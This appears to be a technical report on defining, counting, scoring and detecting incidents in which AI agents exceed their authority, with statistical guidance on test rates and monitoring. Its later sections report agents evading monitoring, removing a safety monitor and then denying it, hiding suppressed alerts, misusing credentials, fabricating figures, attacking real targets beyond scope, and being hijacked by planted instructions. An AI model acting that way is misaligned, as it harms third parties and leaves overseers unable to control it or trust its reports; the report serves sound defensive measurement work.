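Suppose an employee asks the shop's agent to list duplicate customer records, and the agent deletes 2,000 of them. This is a control incident because nobody asked for a deletion, the written scope forbids it, and the loss is significant. Even without a written scope, a request to list records implies that the agent should not delete them. The earlier example, in which an employee told the agent to remove duplicates and it mistook record 4418 for one, is less clear. It looks more like a malfunction because the agent made an error within its task and did not bypass any limit.

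In another case, a hidden line in a customer's email leads the agent to send a $400 refund to an attacker's account. This is a cybersecurity incident, even though the agent was following an instruction. The agencies say only that instructed actions are not "the primary cause" of a control incident, so a control incident may still include some instructed actions. If the attacker asked only for a refund and the agent also switched off its own logging, that uninstructed step could count as a control incident.

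A careless instruction can do as much damage as either of these. Suppose an employee tells the agent to delete inactive accounts, forgetting that the shop marks people who buy only at Christmas as inactive, and the agent deletes the accounts of 600 good customers. This is not a control incident, because the operator's own employee directed the deletion. It may not be a cybersecurity incident either, unless the deletion broke a law or a company policy. A team that used only these two definitions might not record it. The possible second part of SP 800-61 that MeriTalk describes could cover such cases. If the shop requires a manager's approval for bulk deletions and the agent finds a way around that step, it is a control incident, because the employee asked for the deletion but did not ask the agent to avoid the approval.

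Some real incidents are hard to classify for a similar reason. TechRadar reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an evaluation partner left test machines connected to the live internet, although the models' instructions described an offline simulation. If a model attacked a real company because it believed the company was part of the exercise, the operator arguably directed an attack, but not on that company. The agencies list exploiting a misconfiguration "introduced by human error" among their examples of control incidents, which suggests that an operator's mistake does not by itself rule out a control incident, though reviewers could reasonably disagree about this case.

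Suppose the agent tries to make a $900 refund with an administrator's token that it found in a configuration file, and the payment system rejects the attempt because the token has expired. If the agent was allowed to read the file, this is a near-miss. If it had to bypass a file permission first, that step was probably a control incident in itself, regardless of whether the refund went through. The record should also note why the attempt failed, because a working limit on refunds would stop the next attempt too, while an expired token stopped this one only by luck and the next token may be valid.

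Under the statutory definition, the same blocked refund may already be a full incident, because an imminent threat of violating a security policy is enough. A company's incident count could therefore change when it switches definitions, even if it handles prompt injection the same way. A tool call refused because of a typing error is not a near-miss, since it carried no risk of becoming an incident, and counting such failures will make the useful cases harder to find.

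### How the definition changes the count

Suppose a company's agents complete 60,000 runs in a quarter. Its team finds 12 cases of unprompted overreach, 18 harmful prompt injections, 6 harmful careless instructions and 24 dangerous attempts that a control blocked.

| What the company counts | Events | Per 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted overreach only, as in the federal definition | 12 | 2 |
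| Also prompt injection | 30 | 5 |
| Also careless instructions | 36 | 6 |
| Also blocked attempts | 60 | 10 |

The highest rate is five times the lowest, for the same agents in the same quarter. The definition can also change the trend. In the next quarter the company installs a better filter against planted text and moves to a new model that overreaches more often. Injections fall from 18 to 6, and cases of overreach rise from 12 to 16. Incidents rise by a third under the federal definition but fall by about 27%, from 30 to 22, if injections are included. Both figures are correct, and the company needs both to see that the filter worked and that the new model has a problem.

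Excluding injection also gives companies an incentive to blame an attacker, because labeling a doubtful case as injection lowers their count of control incidents. A separate "cause unknown" category prevents this. If 10 of the 30 harmful events not caused by careless instructions were overreach, and the team cannot determine the cause of another 5, it can report between 10 and 15 control incidents.

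Recording blocked attempts as well as harmful events helps separate changes in the agents' behavior from changes in the controls. If harmful events fall from 36 to 20 while blocked attempts rise from 24 to 40, the total is still 60, so the controls are probably stopping a larger share of attempts. If both numbers fall by half, either the agents are attempting less or the monitoring is missing more, and we can't tell which from the counts alone.

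The co-founder of Mitiga, which sells incident response services, objects in TechRadar that the federal document is written from the laboratories' point of view. He notes that it leaves out injection, and that the victims of recent incidents were not the organisations it was written for. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by agents in training or evaluation. He counts over 80 laboratory reports and other documented instances. About half of the incidents reached an outside party, including Australia's Medicare portal and US State Department forms, and none of the affected organisations was training or evaluating such an agent at the time.

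He is right that the definition is more useful to a laboratory. A laboratory wants to know whether its model departs from instructions by itself, and counting injections would make that harder to measure, while a shop that has lost $400 mostly wants to know how much it lost and whether it will happen again. But he goes too far when he says the document names only laboratories as its audience, since he also quotes the line that extends it to deployers, and the definition covers agents in ordinary use. Victims can still report what happened as a cybersecurity incident, as he advises, and the agencies' own comparison of source and target supports that. A deployer can use the federal definition for one line of its statistics and count injections and careless instructions on separate lines.

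The choice of what counts as an incident may soon have legal consequences. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours. The law's definition of a security incident would determine whether a supplier had to report an agent's unauthorised payment.

### Sorting incidents by type

CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) takes a broader approach. CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, is a project of the standards body OASIS Open. It sorts incidents by where they occur:

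- Data incidents include poisoned training data and leaks.
- Model incidents include theft of a model and hidden backdoors.
- Deployment incidents include prompt injection, jailbreaking (getting a model past its safety measures) and "Rogue Agentic AI".
- Infrastructure incidents include break-ins and attacks on software libraries.
- User interaction incidents include using AI to write malware or phishing messages.

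CoSAI therefore puts prompt injection and unprompted overreach in one category, while the federal definition separates them. The grouping helps a responder who does not yet know the cause, because both problems appear in a deployed agent and require the same people at first. It is less helpful for measuring how agents behave. CoSAI defines rogue agentic AI as an agent "taking unexpected actions" and gives the example of one that closes a curtain when a user says "thanks". The definition has no test of significance, so very minor actions can qualify, and what is unexpected depends on the observer. The same closed curtain would be an indirect prompt injection if someone had earlier planted an instruction to close it when the user said "thanks".

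The framework's executive summary uses a different list: performance failures, security vulnerabilities, ethics and bias incidents, and misuse. It has no entry for an agent that acts on its own. The closest is "Unexpected/Harmful Outputs", under performance failures. Two teams following the same framework could classify the same event differently.

In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, presented a simpler division based on its 2021 analysis of 169 AI incidents. Intentional incidents include backdoors and data poisoning. Unintentional ones include unauthorised decisions and user error. The four cases would fall roughly as follows:

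| Case | NIST, NSA and CISA | CoSAI | In-Q-Tel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes records unprompted | Control incident | Deployment: rogue agentic AI | Unintentional |
| Pays an attacker after reading planted text | Cybersecurity incident | Deployment: indirect prompt injection | Intentional |
| Obeys a careless instruction | Neither, unless it breaks a law or policy | No clear category | Unintentional: user error |
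| Fails to make a forbidden refund | Near-miss | No separate category | Unintentional |

Participants in NIST's May workshop asked for consistent terms for classifying incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Until those terms exist, a team can record each incident's cause (the operator, an adversary, nobody or unknown) separately from its location (one of CoSAI's five categories). The team then doesn't have to choose a single scheme, and anyone can recalculate the totals under another definition.

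### Scoring severity

A count treats a misdirected $5 refund and a destroyed customer database as equal. NIST, NSA and CISA ask organisations to set up severity scoring in advance, for near-misses as well as incidents, but leave the scores themselves to future work. CoSAI suggests triage by severity, blast radius, regulatory exposure and the effect on patients or customers, without assigning numbers. A simple scale for agents could give 0 to 3 points for each of four factors:

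| Points | Harm done | Reversibility | Reach | Does it continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing left to undo | Only the agent's test environment | Stopped, cause fixed and checked |
| 1 | Small loss or inconvenience | Fully restored within a day | One internal system | Stopped, cause known but not fixed |
| 2 | Serious loss, interrupted service or exposed personal data | Only partly restored | Several internal systems | Stopped, cause unknown |
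| 3 | Injury, or a loss that threatens the organisation | Cannot be undone | People or systems outside | Still happening, or nobody can tell |

Severity is the sum of the scores, from 0 to 12. Because a sum can hide one extreme score, any incident that scores 3 for harm or for continuing should go straight to the most senior responder.

The incident in which an agent deleted 2,000 records scores 7 points in total. The shop cannot serve those customers for half a day (2 points for harm). The previous night's backup restores all but 40 records created that morning (2 for reversibility). The deletion affected one database (1 for reach). The team has stopped the agent but does not know why it deleted anything (2 for continuing).

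The injected refund cost the shop only $400 (1), but the bank cannot recover the money (3). It involved one internal system (1). When the team finds it, other agents are still reading the mailbox that contains the planted text (3). The total is 8, and the incident goes to the senior responder. So at that moment, the event that the federal definition excludes is the more urgent of the two, which is a good reason to score severity regardless of cause.

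Once the team has fixed and checked both causes, the last factor falls to 0 and both incidents score 5, though few shop owners would consider the two losses equal. They tie because adding the points treats one step of reversibility as equal to one step of harm, and nothing justifies that. The team should therefore keep the four separate scores next to the total, here 2-2-1-0 and 1-3-1-0. It should also record the total both at discovery, to decide whom to wake, and at closure, for the yearly statistics. Averages of either total would mean little, so a table of how many incidents reached each level is safer.

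For a near-miss, the team can score the harm that would probably have followed if the control had failed. It can keep these scores separate from scores for actual harm, because they are guesses and may vary widely from person to person. Before relying on the scale, the team could have two colleagues independently score the same 20 past events, then rewrite any description in the scale that they often interpret differently.

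Missing information is a harder problem, because giving 3 points to everything unknown is cautious but pushes teams towards shutting down more than they need to. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, warns that failing to grasp the scope of an AI incident could lead to "excessive system-wide suspension". Its framework evaluates AI systems by their observability and controllability, roughly whether people can see what a system is doing and contain it. An organisation can check both before an incident, and an agent that does poorly on either will probably leave responders with more unknowns to score.

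## Testing how often an agent exceeds its authority

Once a team has written down an agent's scope, it can test the agent before any customer uses it. The team runs the agent many times on prepared tasks, in a copy of its real environment, and counts the runs in which the agent leaves its scope. The team repeats the test whenever the model, the harness or the permissions change. The resulting rates depend heavily on the choice of tasks, the wording of the instructions and how hard anyone tried to mislead the agent.

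### Rates for harm and for useful work

For prompt injection and other deliberate attacks, the usual measure is

attack success rate = attacks that achieved their goal / attacks attempted

Unprompted overreach has no attacker, so the team counts the agent's own out-of-scope actions:

share of runs out of scope = runs with at least one out-of-scope action / all runs

out-of-scope actions per run = out-of-scope actions / all runs

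out-of-scope actions per thousand = 1,000 × out-of-scope actions / all actions

In a hypothetical test, the online shop's refund agent completes 500 runs, averaging 20 tool calls each. It exceeds its scope in four runs, making one forbidden refund in each of three and 37 in the fourth. That is 0.8% of runs, 0.08 forbidden actions per run and 4 per thousand actions. The fourth run accounts for nearly all of the last two figures. The per-thousand rate also halves if a new version of the agent makes twice as many calls because it checks every record twice, even though the shop loses just as much money. The share of runs is therefore the best headline figure, with the number of forbidden actions beside it to show how far a bad run goes.

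An agent that refused every request would score zero on all of these. The team therefore also measures how much legitimate work the agent completes, first without an attack and then with one. Three versions of the refund agent might compare like this (the numbers are invented):

| Version | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 90% | 75% | 10% |
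| Asks a person whenever an email contains an instruction | 60% | 55% | 1% |
| Refuses everything | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The second version is much safer but completes a third fewer tasks. Whether that is a good trade depends on the cost of a misdirected refund and of the extra staff time. An agent can also pay the right customer and obey the planted text in the same run. The middle column should exclude such runs, or the agent will get credit for completing a task even though the attack succeeded.

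### A larger set of proposed measures

*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) surveys the ways attackers can reach an agent and defines six measures that a team can compute before deployment. It also defines two measures of response, time to contain and patch half-life.

| Measure | Definition | Published results? |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe action rate | Scenarios with a policy violation / all scenarios | Close equivalents |
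| Policy adherence rate | Actions that comply with policy / all actions | Proposed only |
| Out-of-role action rate | Actions outside the agent's list of allowed tools and parameters / all actions | Proposed only |
| Privilege-escalation distance | Fewest steps from an untrusted input to a privileged action | Proposed only |
| Retrieval risk score | Σ αᵢ × r(dᵢ), where r(dᵢ) is the risk of document i and αᵢ the agent's reliance on it | Proposed only |
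| Cost-exploit susceptibility | Expected cost of the agent's actions over a fixed number of steps under attack | Proposed only |

The survey contains no measured values for any of the six. The test results discussed below come closest to the unsafe action rate. As defined, that rate pools harmless and hostile scenarios, so it changes with the mix. If an agent violates policy in 2% of harmless scenarios and 20% of hostile ones, the pooled rate is 11% when half the scenarios are hostile and 3.8% when one in ten is. Reporting a separate rate for each type of scenario avoids this problem.

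The policy adherence rate counts individual actions, so it can make a bad agent look good. An agent that breaks a rule once in every run of 100 actions has an adherence rate of 99% and an unsafe action rate of 100%. The out-of-role action rate is one minus the policy adherence rate, unless the policy covers more than the list of allowed tools. The refund agent's policy does, because a permitted refund can still go to the wrong customer.

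The other three need more work before a team could rely on them. Privilege-escalation distance is calculated from a system's design, without test runs. In the shop, a customer's email is about three steps from a refund: model input, tool call, payment system. A higher number is supposed to mean more barriers, but by default every step counts the same, so a weak filter adds as much distance as a manager's approval. The retrieval risk score is a weighted average, which suits a gradual risk better than a planted instruction. If the agent relies 95% on a safe order record (risk 0) and 5% on a poisoned email (risk 1), the score is only 0.05, even though an attacker needs only one poisoned email. Cost-exploit susceptibility measures the cost of computing, storage and network traffic, so it would not include a stolen refund unless the team added the refund to the list of costs.

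### How little a clean test rules out

A model's output varies from run to run, so one clean run is very weak evidence. If the chance of a breach is *p* in each run and the runs are independent, the chance of no breach in *n* runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n for all but very small n

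| Clean runs | Breach rates the test cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 95% |
| 30 | Up to about 10% |
| 300 | Up to about 1% |
| 3,000 | Up to about 0.1% |

Even a 0.1% breach rate is high for a busy agent. At that rate, the chance of at least one breach in 1,000 runs is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. A company whose agent handles 1,000 requests a day would have a breach on most days, even if the agent had completed 3,000 test runs in a row without one.

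Running that many tests is expensive when the tasks are long. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and set models the task of taking it over. Because the takeover was assigned, this test measures skill rather than whether a model stays in scope. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that rate, 3,000 runs would take 46,000 hours and cost about half a million dollars. Teams that test agents on tasks this long will usually have only dozens of runs, and therefore wide intervals.

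When a test does find breaches, the team can use the Wilson interval, a standard formula that behaves well for small rates. With an observed rate *p* in *n* runs and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs between

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Dehghantanha recommends the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the observed runs and records how much the breach rate varies. This works when the observed runs include breaches. If a test finds none, every new sample will also have none, and the bootstrap will give an interval from 0% to 0% even though the true rate may be higher.

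All of these formulas assume independent runs. Repeating one scenario five times gives less information than running five different scenarios, because an agent that fails once on a scenario is likely to fail on it again. If each of 100 scenarios runs five times and the correlation between repeats is 0.5, the 500 runs give about as much information as 167 independent runs (500 / (1 + 4 × 0.5)).

Comparing two versions of an agent takes even more runs. Dehghantanha suggests testing automatically after every change, with, for example, 100 trials for each type of attack, and blocking any release whose unsafe action rate rises by more than two percentage points. But 100 trials are too few to detect such a small rise reliably. If the true rate is 5% before and after a harmless change, chance alone will trigger the block about one time in five for each type of attack. The team would need roughly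 2,200 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 5% to 7%. A small team could run a few hundred trials, block a release only after a large rise, and pool results over several weeks to look for a gradual one.

### AISI's 122 runs in July 2026

The best-documented count of out-of-scope actions comes from an accident in July 2026. AISI was comparing two simulated networks by having seven models attack them when its security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving a test machine. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, a review of all 122 runs found 10 in which an agent had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations, with 19 such actions in total. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, partly because a human reviewer rejected one of an agent's contributions.

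Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% interval of about 4.5 to 14.4%. That figure averages over models that behaved very differently:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% (11 to 35%) |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% (0.5 to 14%) |
| The other five together | 44 | 0 | 0% (up to about 7%) |

A company considering Mythos 5 would learn little from the 8.2% figure. The 19 actions average 0.16 per run, but most were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so they do not amount to 19 separate failures. Some runs also influenced others, because one agent left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used. The true intervals are therefore wider than the ones above.

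The test conditions were far from those of an ordinary product. AISI had opened internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to see the most the models could do. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the task description led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the intended limits, though some agents overstepped even with a correct description. AISI also could not establish when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

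So the 8.2% cannot serve as an estimate for deployed agents. It does show that current models will sometimes exceed their authority without anyone asking them to. It also shows that the next tests should vary the difficulty of the task, the wording of the scope and the openness of the network.

### Four tests of GPT-6 Astra that disagree

In September, AISI built simulations of difficult security tasks in which other language models stood in for the internet and the agents could not reach any real system. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (an attack on software that other people's systems depend on) in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

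*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), AISI's paper on the test, describes five runs from each starting situation, with at most 200 turns per run, maximum reasoning effort for most tests, and no cyber safeguards. AISI thinks the safeguards would probably have blocked much of the behaviour.

The wording of the scope made a large difference. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, summarises AISI's comparison. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in bounds, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%, with an interval of roughly 0.1 to 1.4%) when AISI ruled the internet out more explicitly. The 12% is well below the 29.2% that Help Net Security reports, so the two figures presumably cover different sets of starting situations. The clearer instruction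 cut the rate by a factor of 30, which is a strong argument for the written scope described earlier, but a company that cannot accept one breach in 250 runs needs to close the network as well.

Astra also often asked for permission first. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated that as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A person who read the request might have refused it. The September rates therefore apply to an agent that nobody is supervising, and many companies run their agents that way at night.

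AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation. Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated and sometimes correctly identified errors in the simulation. If it attacked only because it had correctly concluded that nothing was real, the rates overstate the danger. But OpenAI notes that in earlier incidents, other companies' models went out of scope after wrongly describing parts of a real environment as simulated, so a model's belief that it is in a test offers little protection against it acting out of scope.

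OpenAI's own tests put the same two models in the opposite order:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Bearing on ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI: simulated security tasks | 29.2% of runs | 6.3% | Very hard tasks, safeguards off, nobody answering questions |
| OpenAI: very hard security tasks with a planted forbidden target | 0% | 55.4% | Similar pressure, but only two kinds of planted target |
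| OpenAI: office tasks, with rules on when to ask the user | 3.0% | 8.0% | Realistic applications, but tasks designed to invite mistakes |
| OpenAI: replay of 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks | 0.063% of tasks | 0.135% | Real requests, but from one company and with simulated tools |

Skill explains part of the reversal. The AISI figure counts only completed attacks, and Astra is much more skilled than Sol. On the Zero Energy network, Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol failed every time. Skill is probably not the whole explanation, since AISI saw more unsanctioned activity of several kinds from Astra, and Astra made no attempt on OpenAI's planted targets. OpenAI says that it penalises cheating and unauthorised actions in training. Astra may have learned to recognise the planted target as cheating without applying the same lesson to software on the open internet, but neither test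 can show whether this happened. For a buyer, the table shows that a rate measured on one kind of task does not carry over to another, and that even the ranking of two models may not.

The office test is the most relevant to the online shop because it includes unauthorised transactions. Without instructions on when to ask, Sol made one in 38.0% of cases and Astra in 6.8%. With those instructions, Sol's rate fell to 7.4% and Astra's to 4.3%. Adding the instructions therefore reduced Sol's rate nearly as much as switching to Astra without them would have. OpenAI's table does not give the number of runs, so readers cannot calculate confidence intervals. Small differences may be due to chance, such as Astra leaking data in 4.3% of cases without the instructions and 4.5% with them.

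The replay comes closest to ordinary work. OpenAI took past coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the last step, had each model produce a new last step, and graded the result with an automated monitor. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times for serious misbehaviour, such as using a credential without permission, and Sol 73 times. The difference is unlikely to be chance, since the intervals for the two rates are about 0.04 to 0.09% for Astra and 0.11 to 0.17% for Sol. At Astra's rate, a company with 1,000 such tasks a day would see a serious flag roughly every day and a half.

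Flags are not confirmed breaches, though, and at rates this low the grader's errors matter a great deal. A monitor that wrongly flagged one harmless task in 2,000 would produce about 27 flags from these tasks, most of Astra's total. Security operations centres face the same base-rate problem, which is why Dehghantanha advises having people check 10 to 20% of automatic grades and never letting an agent grade itself. Astra's reasoning also showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, against 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

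### How the attacker's effort changes the score

When a test does involve an attacker, the result depends on how often the attacker may try. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the others, then

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, measured Astra's resistance to prompt injection with 1,810 selected attacks. OpenAI reports an estimated 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds against Astra, compared with 27.0% against Sol. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance for a single attempt would be about 0.6% for Astra and 2.1% for Sol. Under the same assumptions, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds against Astra would be about 45%.

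That last figure is only as reliable as its assumption. If Astra were always vulnerable in 8.5% of the scenarios and never in the rest, the 15-attempt result would be the same, but further attempts would gain the attacker nothing. Gray Swan provided results at 1, 10 and 15 attempts, which help distinguish these cases. A success rate that has levelled off by 15 attempts suggests a few weak spots to fix, while one that is still rising suggests that further attempts would help the attacker.

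A static test uses a fixed list of attacks, while an adaptive test lets the attacker read the agent's answers and change approach. Static lists age quickly, and OpenAI retired two of its older prompt-injection tests because recent models score too well on them for the results to be useful. Its fixed set of jailbreaks makes earlier models look worse by comparison, because attackers wrote the prompts to defeat those models. To check that Astra had not just learned one attacker's habits, OpenAI drew half of the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training. Its adaptive test used attackers that adjust over several turns. When the attacker is allowed *n* attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

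The result of a security test can depend on how long the testers keep working. In July 2025, in an early government test of a commercial agent, a team from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team found two new vulnerabilities and at first judged them useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. After further analysis, it combined them with a hijacking of the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. Had the team stopped at its first judgment, it would have reported no successful attack. OpenAI's account omits how many hours the team spent, so readers cannot compare the 50% success rate with later results.

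Unprompted overreach involves no attacker, but the agent's own budget matters much as an attacker's would. AISI has found that raising the limit on an agent's computing changes both its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. An agent limited to 50 steps in a test may never run out of permitted options, while the deployed version, with a limit of 500, may do so every day. A test should therefore allow at least as many steps as the agent will have in use.

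### What to publish with a rate

Six items are enough for a reader to judge a rate and for another team to repeat the test. The table lists them for a hypothetical injection test of the refund agent and for AISI's July runs.

| Item | Refund agent | AISI, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, exact version and reasoning setting | Seven models, including Mythos 5 (43 runs) and GPT-5.6 Sol (35) |
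| Harness | Version 12; standing instructions attached; injection filter on; 40 steps at most | Isolated virtual machines; developers' misuse filters off; no live monitoring of the runs |
| Permissions | Read payments and email; refund up to $500; no internet | Open internet access |
| Attacker budget | 15 attempts per scenario by a tester who sees the agent's replies | No attacker |
| Runs | 200 scenarios, each counted once; state reset between attempts | 122 runs on two simulated networks; some had a faulty task description, and some influenced others |
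| Result and interval | Attack succeeded in 9 scenarios: 4.5% (2.4 to 8.3%) | Unsanctioned action in 10 runs: 8.2% (4.5 to 14.4%) |

The refund agent's 4.5% is a rate per scenario after up to 15 attempts, so the attacker budget has to be reported with it. The shop would also publish the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completed in the same test. A team should say beforehand when it will stop adding runs. If it keeps going until the rate looks acceptable, the reported interval is no longer valid. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that adds runs where the estimate is still uncertain and stops where it is precise enough, which saves money without letting anyone choose when to stop based on the result.

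A change to any of the first three items makes the old rate out of date. Switching the refund agent to a new model calls for a new test. So does raising its limit from $500 to $1,000 or deleting a sentence from its instructions, as the drop from 60 breaches to 2 in AISI's simulations suggests.

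## Detecting harmful actions and measuring detection

A test can show that the refund agent leaves its scope in, say, one run in 250, but it can't predict which runs those will be once the agent is working for real customers. The team has to notice them while they are under way or soon afterwards. How likely it is to do so depends on which records it watches and the rule it uses to identify harmful actions. Few teams know how well either works until they plant some harmful actions and count how many they catch.

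### Five places to observe an agent

Suppose the shop owes a customer $900 for a duplicate payment. The written scope tells the agent to pass anything above $500 to a person, but the agent makes three refunds of $300 and reports the case as closed. The team could look for this in five places:

| Where the team looks | What it would find here | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model output and reasoning | Perhaps a written plan to stay under the limit | Anything the model did not write down |
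| Harness | Three refund calls, their amounts and the employee's request | Programs and further agents that run outside the harness |
| Host machine | Nothing unusual | Harm that goes through a permitted tool |
| Network | Three ordinary connections to the payment system | The content of encrypted traffic, and harm done at a permitted address |
| Identity and audit logs of the payment system | Three refunds to one card by the agent's account | The task, the agent's reasons, and attempts that never reached the system |

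The host and network records would be far more useful if the agent had opened a file of passwords or contacted an unknown website. The harness log is usually the most informative source because it records both the request and the action. But an agent can start other programs that the harness does not cover. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports several cases at OpenAI in which an agent launched a new deployment with monitoring turned off. OpenAI could still observe the original agent, but not the new deployment.

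### The agent's account and the receiving system's log

The same article describes an agent that gave a false account of its work. A user asked an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to copy a piece of code without changing the existing tools. While doing this, the agent and a helper agent removed a safety monitor. Astra reported that the work was done, and when the user asked directly whether it had removed the monitor, it said no. Comparing the code before and after the change would have shown the removal.

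In another case that month, a researcher told an agent not to post anything in Slack, the workplace chat program. The agent also stopped safety alerts that would have gone to people, then reported only that it had sent no messages. An agent's report can therefore be accurate and still omit important actions. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes a model that used an exposed API key without permission while looking for a county's earnings figures. When it did not find them, it made some up and presented them as coming from a legitimate source.

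The receiving system's log is better evidence because the agent does not write it. In the refund case, the payment system will list three transfers whatever the agent reports. But the log does not record the agent's task, and it is much less useful if the agent gains administrator rights over the system that keeps it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety monitors* cites researchers who found that rogue agents had erased records or made them inaccessible. The shop should therefore send a copy of the payment log to a machine where the agent has no account.

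### Monitoring in the October practices

Two of the ten practices from NIST, NSA and CISA cover detection. According to National Law Review's summary, operators should define each agent's security boundary and scope of action, then monitor the model, harness, host and network. Agents should not be able to reach the monitors or their logs. Operators should also attack their own monitors to find weaknesses, and treat the text a monitor reads as a possible attack on it. A monitor is often a language model itself, so planted instructions can mislead it just as they can mislead an agent.

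The agencies also recommend canaries, planted items that no legitimate task requires. The shop might put a fake administrator token in a configuration file and have the payment system raise an alarm whenever anyone presents it. False alarms are rare because the token has no proper use, although an employee testing old credentials could cause one. However, a canary only catches an agent that touches it, so it would have missed the agent that split the refund.

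The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* notes that the agencies also want a shutdown policy for monitor outages and tampering. The shop would have to decide in advance whether its agent may keep working when nobody can observe it. An agent that moves money should probably stop, while one that drafts emails for staff to check could reasonably continue.

The Mitiga co-founder complained in TechRadar that this list of layers leaves out identity, in which he includes accounts, tokens and OAuth grants (permissions that let one program act for a user in another). He recommends recording what is normal for each agent's identity in the systems it acts on, and raising an alert when the agent departs from it.

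The criticism is strongest for a company that rents its agent and has little besides its own account logs. A laboratory that tests an agent in a sealed environment has less need of these logs, but the model that used the exposed API key shows that laboratories sometimes need them too. The agencies do address identity elsewhere, by asking operators to limit each agent's access and to revoke credentials after an incident. They omit it only from the list of places to monitor, and a deployer can easily add it.

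SC Media recommends sending tool calls, task limits and agent identities to the SIEM system that analysts already use, warning that a parallel system for agents "produces a second console nobody watches".

### Three kinds of detection rule

A rule can look for a known pattern, for a departure from the agent's past behaviour, or for a departure from its written scope. The refund agent might have one of each:

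| Rule | Example | Typical false alarm | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known pattern | A program reads the file that holds the administrator's token | The nightly backup reads the same file | The agent splits a refund, which nobody has stored as a pattern |
| Past behaviour | More than 70 refunds in a day | The rush of returns after Christmas | One refund to the wrong person |
| Written scope | Refunds for one duplicate payment total more than $500 | A manager has approved an exception that nobody wrote down | The agent mistakes two genuine orders for a duplicate payment and refunds one |

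The limit of 70 comes from a common formula, the historical average plus three standard deviations, here 40 + 3 × 10. Using this formula means treating past behaviour as acceptable. If the agent has been splitting refunds since its first day, the splits are part of the average, and the rule will never flag them.

A scope rule avoids that problem because it compares each action with what the operator allowed, whether or not the agent has done it before. It is also the only one of the three that would catch the split $900 refund, as long as it adds up refunds for the same payment.

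SC Media gives a sample rule that raises an alert if a credential appears in an unexpected place, or if the agent uses a tool outside its task, produces far more output than usual, or exceeds its limit on calls to other systems. The output test compares the agent with its past behaviour, while the others compare it with written expectations. SC Media admits that most organisations lack a register of agents detailed enough to support such a rule. It suggests starting with a manually kept list of the agents that touch the most important work, including each agent's owner and the tools it may call.

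Adding rules catches more harmful actions but also produces more false alarms, which can quickly make the few real ones hard to find. To tune a rule, a team therefore has to know how many harmful actions the rule misses and how many false alarms it raises.

### Measuring detection

Five measures cover most of what a team needs to know. The figures below are invented.

| Measure | Calculation | The refund agent in one month |
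|---|---|---|
| Planted actions caught | Planted out-of-scope actions caught / all planted | 170 / 200 = 85% |
| Actions before detection | Out-of-scope actions that took effect before a responder or automatic control recognised the problem | Median 2, worst case 37 |
| Usable records | Actions with a usable record / all actions | 57,000 / 60,000 = 95% |
| Monitor outage | Time the agent ran while no alert could reach a responder | 9 of 720 hours |
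| Right decisions | Serious alerts that led to the right decision / all serious alerts | 18 / 20 = 90% |

Counting harmful actions before detection accounts for an agent's speed, which time to detect does not. The count can still mislead if the team leaves out incidents its monitors missed. Suppose monitors catch five incidents after 1, 2, 2, 3 and 5 harmful actions, and miss four others that come to light only later. The median for the five detected incidents is 2. If the team treats the four missed incidents as having higher counts than the other five, the median for all nine is 5.

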